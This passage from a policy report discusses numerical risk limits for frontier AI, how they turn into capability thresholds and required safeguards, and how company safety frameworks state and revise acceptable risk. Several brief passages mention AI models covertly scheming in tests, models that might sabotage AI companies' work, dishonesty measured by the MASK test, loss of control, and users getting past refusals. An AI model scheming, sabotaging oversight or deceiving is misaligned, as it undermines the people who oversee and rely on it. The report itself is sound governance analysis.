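Safety engineers also expect developers to record the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all precautions, and to name someone who accepts it. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that reduced how often a model schemed, or covertly pursued its own aims, in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a rate in tests isn't a probability of harm. A safety case can make that decision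 visible, but it can't replace the limit. The York team's own worked example begins with the claim that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". This claim has no probability attached, and no developer could prove it.

### The test in the draft rule

The last blank in the draft rule needs a figure, and whose estimate it comes from matters as much as which one it is. The mean is the natural choice for a model that the developer can withdraw, provided that the evaluator calculates it and includes the chance that the analysis is flawed. For open weights, the regulator can't correct a mistake later and should demand more confidence:

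The release may go ahead if the evaluator's mean estimate of the increase in the probability of harm, including an allowance for flaws in the analysis, is within the developer's limit. If the developer will publish the model's weights, the 95th percentile of the estimate must also be within the limit.

The developer would submit its estimate in a safety case begun before training, and the regulator would choose and pay the evaluator. If the mean of 0.08 already includes the allowance for flaws, the developer may offer the model as an online service but may not publish its weights, because the 95th percentile is 0.25. To publish them, it would have to make the model less useful to criminals or find better evidence that the increase is small.

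## Turning the limit into rules that developers can follow

Developers update their AI models every few weeks, but a single risk model can take a month to build. A company can't repeat the whole estimate for every update or smaller decision, such as whether employees may use a half-trained model, but it can repeat a set of tests. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, with experts calculating the risk in advance and converting the limit into test results that trigger particular safeguards.

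### From a limit to a capability threshold

The conversion has four steps:

1. Set the limit on risk.
2. Build risk models of the main routes to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which a model without extra safeguards would push the risk past the limit.
4. Find safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit, and require them from that level of ability on.

For the third step, Koessler and colleagues suggest drawing on near misses, small incidents and capability trends as well as the risk models. Companies that set capability thresholds already do something similar, but they seem to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that is. Such a threshold can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenders may have caught up. Calculating the probability can therefore sometimes work in a developer's favor.

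*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, splits the result into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks something that makes harm more likely, usually a model's score on a test. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get past the model's refusals. Every threshold for a risk indicator is paired with one for a control indicator, which the safeguards must meet once the model reaches the risk threshold.

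In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, the developer must protect its weights to the third of five security levels to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. A complete rule would need at least one more control indicator, because protecting the weights from theft doesn't stop criminals from paying for access to the model.

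The framework has three types of control: security against theft, protection against misuse (such as filters and identity checks), and assurance, which is evidence that a model able to cause a catastrophe on its own will not do so. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance method that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

Choosing any two of the limit, the model's ability and the safeguards determines the third. Because few safeguards work against the worst harms, developers mostly have to control the risk by limiting what their models can do, although in theory they could offset every gain in ability with better safeguards. Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't reach the required level of control should stop development until it can. To make a stop less likely, they recommend predicting a model's abilities before training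 starts and preparing the safeguards in advance.

### A conversion for the cyberattack rule

In the running example, a developer's models may together add 0.10 percentage points to the yearly probability of a major cyberattack. Suppose the developer has only one new model, which it offers as an online service. If safeguards remove a share *b* of the risk that the model would otherwise add, the rule becomes

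added risk without safeguards × (1 − b) ≤ 0.10.

A model that would add 0.40 points needs safeguards that remove at least 75% of the added risk, because 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. A model that would add 1.00 point needs safeguards that remove 90%. Experts then have to describe what a model at each of these levels can do. A first attempt might look like this, with all the entries invented:

| What the model can do in tests | Added risk without safeguards | Share of that risk the safeguards must remove |
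|---|---|---|
| Help with single tasks, such as writing a deceptive email | Up to 0.10 points | None |
| Help a skilled person break into well-defended test networks | 0.10 to 0.40 points | 75% |
| Break into the same networks with little human help | 0.40 to 1.00 points | 90% |
| Plan and complete whole attacks on such networks alone | Over 1.00 point | More than 90%, or no release |

Engineers would work with the first and last columns, and the middle column gives the reasoning that links them. The first column still needs a lot of detail. Someone has to build the test networks, decide how well defended they should be, and define "little help" in hours of a person's time.

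Each row also covers a wide range of risk. A model that would add 0.12 points must meet the same 75% requirement as one that would add 0.40, although removing a sixth of the first model's added risk would be enough to meet the limit. More rows would make the requirements less excessive, but only if experts could tell the levels apart.

The conversion also doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Experts who can't distinguish a 52% chance of a break-in from a 54% chance can't place the boundary between the first two rows precisely either. But they make that error once, before anyone knows whose model will be near the boundary, and it affects all developers alike, so a company would find it harder to adjust the figure to suit its own release.

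Because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, a developer could publish the weights only of models in the first row.

A table like this goes out of date even if the models stay the same. Suppose the number of criminal groups capable of a large attack doubled from 20 to 40. A model that used to add 0.08 points would now add about 0.16 and belong in the second row. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track outside indicators too, such as how often criminals use language models.

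### Tiers based on expected harm

A capability threshold can also be a fallback when nobody can estimate the harm. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) set out this approach in *Risk Tiers* after a meeting at the University of Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm, perhaps labelled "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires.

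The tiers come from a grid of likelihood and severity. For instance, a minor harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not at 95%, while a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%.

Caputo and colleagues add a safety margin, or buffer, to each boundary. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poorer, and wider still in the upper tiers. In the cyberattack table, a buffer might lower the first boundary from 0.10 points to 0.05.

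Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits numerical tiers because companies already report many incidents, and because AI will probably help criminals attack weak systems before it helps them attack strong ones. Smaller attacks would provide data for estimating the risk of larger ones. That is plausible for attacks of ordinary size, but the probability of a $10 billion attack would depend on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

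They are less hopeful about measuring damage to fundamental rights or the severity of a loss of control. For harms like these, they would describe a few representative scenarios and use partial versions of each as the lower tiers. They would use capability tiers only as a last resort, for risks that don't fit a scenario either, whereas most companies start with capabilities.

A system's tier can change during its life. Developers would first classify the system from a forecast before training, test it during and after training, and reclassify it after release if, for example, someone found a new way to get around its refusals. Caputo and colleagues also want governments to supply information about attackers.

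### Arguments for a numerical limit

A numerical limit lets companies choose how to comply. Suppose a model would add 0.20 points, and either of two safeguards would halve that, but one costs $5 million a year and the other $20 million. If the regulator sets only the limit, the company will buy the cheaper safeguard and has a reason to look for an even cheaper one. If the regulator prescribes the expensive one, the company will pay four times as much for the same safety. Koessler and colleagues add that AI changes quickly, so a regulator that prescribes safeguards may lock in measures that soon become outdated.

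This freedom makes the regulator's job harder, because the regulator must judge whether each company's own mix of safeguards works instead of checking whether every company has installed the same filter. Caputo and colleagues think prescribing safeguards may be better while the science is young or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They suggest that protection against theft of model weights might be worth requiring regardless of cost.

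Koessler and colleagues concede that comparing different risks on one scale doesn't strictly require a limit, since risk estimates alone would allow it. The limit adds a commitment to act. A company can ignore an alarming estimate, but it can't do so quietly if it has already promised to stop at 0.10 points.

### Arguments against one

Most objections to numerical limits are objections to the estimates. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the top of the range for yearly losses was about 200 times the bottom. A limit of "0.10 percentage points" looks exact, and people who see an estimate of 0.08 next to it may forget that the true figure could be ten times as high. This false precision could make a release look safer than admitting ignorance would. Participants in the OECD's 2025 workshop who doubted the comparison with aviation and nuclear power had a related worry.

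Anthropic gives a similar reason for not defining its own thresholds more precisely. It says that at this point in AI's development it cannot describe in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge every company's argument.

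Another objection is that a general-purpose model is like electricity, because people use it in so many ways that its maker cannot foresee or take responsibility for them all. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but reply that regulators can decide which harms a developer must answer for, just as courts decide which consequences of an act a defendant must answer for. They think the case for a limit is strongest when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the harm. A major cyberattack fits this description if criminals use the developer's model directly, but less well if they use another company's product built on that model.

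### Every threshold accepts some risk

A company that sets a capability threshold is also deciding how much risk to accept. If it releases a model just below the threshold, it has accepted whatever chance of catastrophe remains, which might be one in a million or one in a hundred. Campos and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

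The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, made a related criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). A company that plans to go ahead once certain safeguards are in place implies that it is confident they will prevent a disaster. In the institute's view, nobody understands advanced AI well enough to be that confident.

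A capability threshold can hide the probability that a model has crossed it. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out is cautious. But an evaluator who saw a 2% chance that Astra had those capabilities and one who saw a 40% chance could both have agreed with the announcement and still disagreed completely about what OpenAI should do next.

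This reply shows that companies already make the judgment, but not that writing down a number would improve it. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically. It could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability was very beneficial.

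If the exception for benefits lets a company set its limit aside whenever a model looks valuable enough, the limit hardly constrains the company, because valuable models are the ones it most wants to release. Someone outside the company should therefore decide when any such exception applies. This is consistent with the general view in the survey by Schuett and colleagues that companies should not set thresholds alone.

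### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to say how much risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code must set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, and explain how those thresholds guide their decisions.

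However, the code doesn't require companies to state a probability. A company can define its tiers by what its models can do, and may add risk estimates. It must apply a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail, but the code doesn't specify the margin's size. A company can therefore comply without deciding whether it would accept a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe.

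The nonprofit METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a template for a safety framework based mainly on the code. It has one section on deciding whether risk is acceptable and another on when the company expects to reach higher tiers. The second section is useful even without probabilities, because it gives regulators advance notice of the safeguards a company will need.

In the United States, minimum standards under the White House's voluntary AI accord are due in January 2027. It isn't yet clear whether they will contain a numerical limit.

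### What company frameworks say in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published new or revised frameworks between April and July 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected these and earlier versions and compared them. The five companies describe acceptable risk in quite different words:

| Company | Date | Standard for acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | For the whole industry, a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold; for its own models, an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |
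| OpenAI | May 2026 | Remaining risk "within acceptable levels", judged with capability tiers and safety margins |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | A judgment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable once a model reaches a critical capability level |
| Meta | April 2026 | For a "high" risk model, safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| xAI | June 2026 | "Systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin, for each risk and for the total |

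Anthropic's recommendations come close to setting a limit on added risk. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For models that might sabotage the work of an AI company or government, the test is whether the models would cause "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Both standards compare a probability with a baseline, as the inequality does, but use "significantly" and "substantially" in place of Y.

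Anthropic does set a numerical threshold for one ability, automated research. A model passes it if, among other conditions, AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would otherwise be. The number helps people agree on whether a model has passed the threshold, but doesn't show how much risk Anthropic would accept on either side of it. Anthropic's separate compliance document for California's law sets out capability tiers for cyberattacks and other risks.

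OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the most explicit about probability. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might change that judgment. But its description of how it accepts risk sets no maximum probability, so an outsider who saw OpenAI's estimate still couldn't tell whether OpenAI should have stopped.

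The xAI framework has become less numerical. Zhu reports that until June 2026, part of xAI's criterion for release was that a model be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version has only the general wording in the table. Anyone with the test could check the old criterion, although it wasn't demanding and didn't measure harm.

### How specific the promises are

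*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough comparison of company frameworks so far. In December 2025, they scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%.

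None of the 12 companies defined the risk it would tolerate by combining severity with probability, or described how it had decided what to tolerate. They also lacked the details needed to turn a limit into rules. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which people get past them. None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk within its stated limits. Ten of the 12 hardly tracked changes in the outside world, such as in attackers' abilities.

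The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, based the criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would lose points. They also scored companies' written promises, not what the companies do. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. But however the frameworks are scored, none of them states an acceptable probability, and the changes that Zhu quotes don't add one.

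### How long the promises last

A limit set in advance restrains a company only if the company can't quietly change it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. However, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in its April 2026 revision.

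Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes. For 64% of the significant changes, the account either didn't mention the change or named only the general topic. This was true of 70% of weakened commitments but only 52% of strengthened ones, so companies were more open about improvements. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

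Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a capability threshold for automated AI research partly by progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020 to 2024. The September 2025 version of its safety framework dropped the "2x" and the dates, although the company described its thresholds as "sharpened" when announcing it. Without a number, it is harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

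Language models did much of the sorting in this study, and no other person independently repeated Zhu's coding. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. If partial announcements count as disclosure, the share of hidden changes falls from 64% to 30%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is more robust, because it held when other models repeated part of the coding and when Zhu left out any one company.

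Existing laws only partly address the problem. California requires a large developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change. The EU code requires a changelog and gives companies five business days to send the new version to regulators. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general explanation, so Zhu proposes that companies also list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026.

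### Adding capability thresholds to the draft rule

The draft rule so far applies when a developer releases a model. Thieves could steal the weights before then, and a model could cause harm while only the company's employees were using it. Capability thresholds can cover this earlier period:

The regulator will convert the limit into capability thresholds and publish the safeguards that each one requires. A developer must have a threshold's safeguards working before it uses or releases a model that may have passed that threshold. The regulator will review the thresholds at least once a year, list every change, and say whether each change makes the rule stricter or looser.

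The words "may have passed" put the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator sets the thresholds because it already supplies the baseline and the scenarios, and because a company that set its own thresholds might move them when a model came close.

The developer must still submit a full estimate before release, because separate thresholds can miss small improvements that multiply.

If a safety buffer moves the first boundary in the table to 0.05 points, the hypothetical model that adds 0.08 points falls into the second row. Its developer needs safeguards that remove 75% of the added risk. These would reduce the increase to 0.02 points and leave 0.08 points of the developer's share for its next models.
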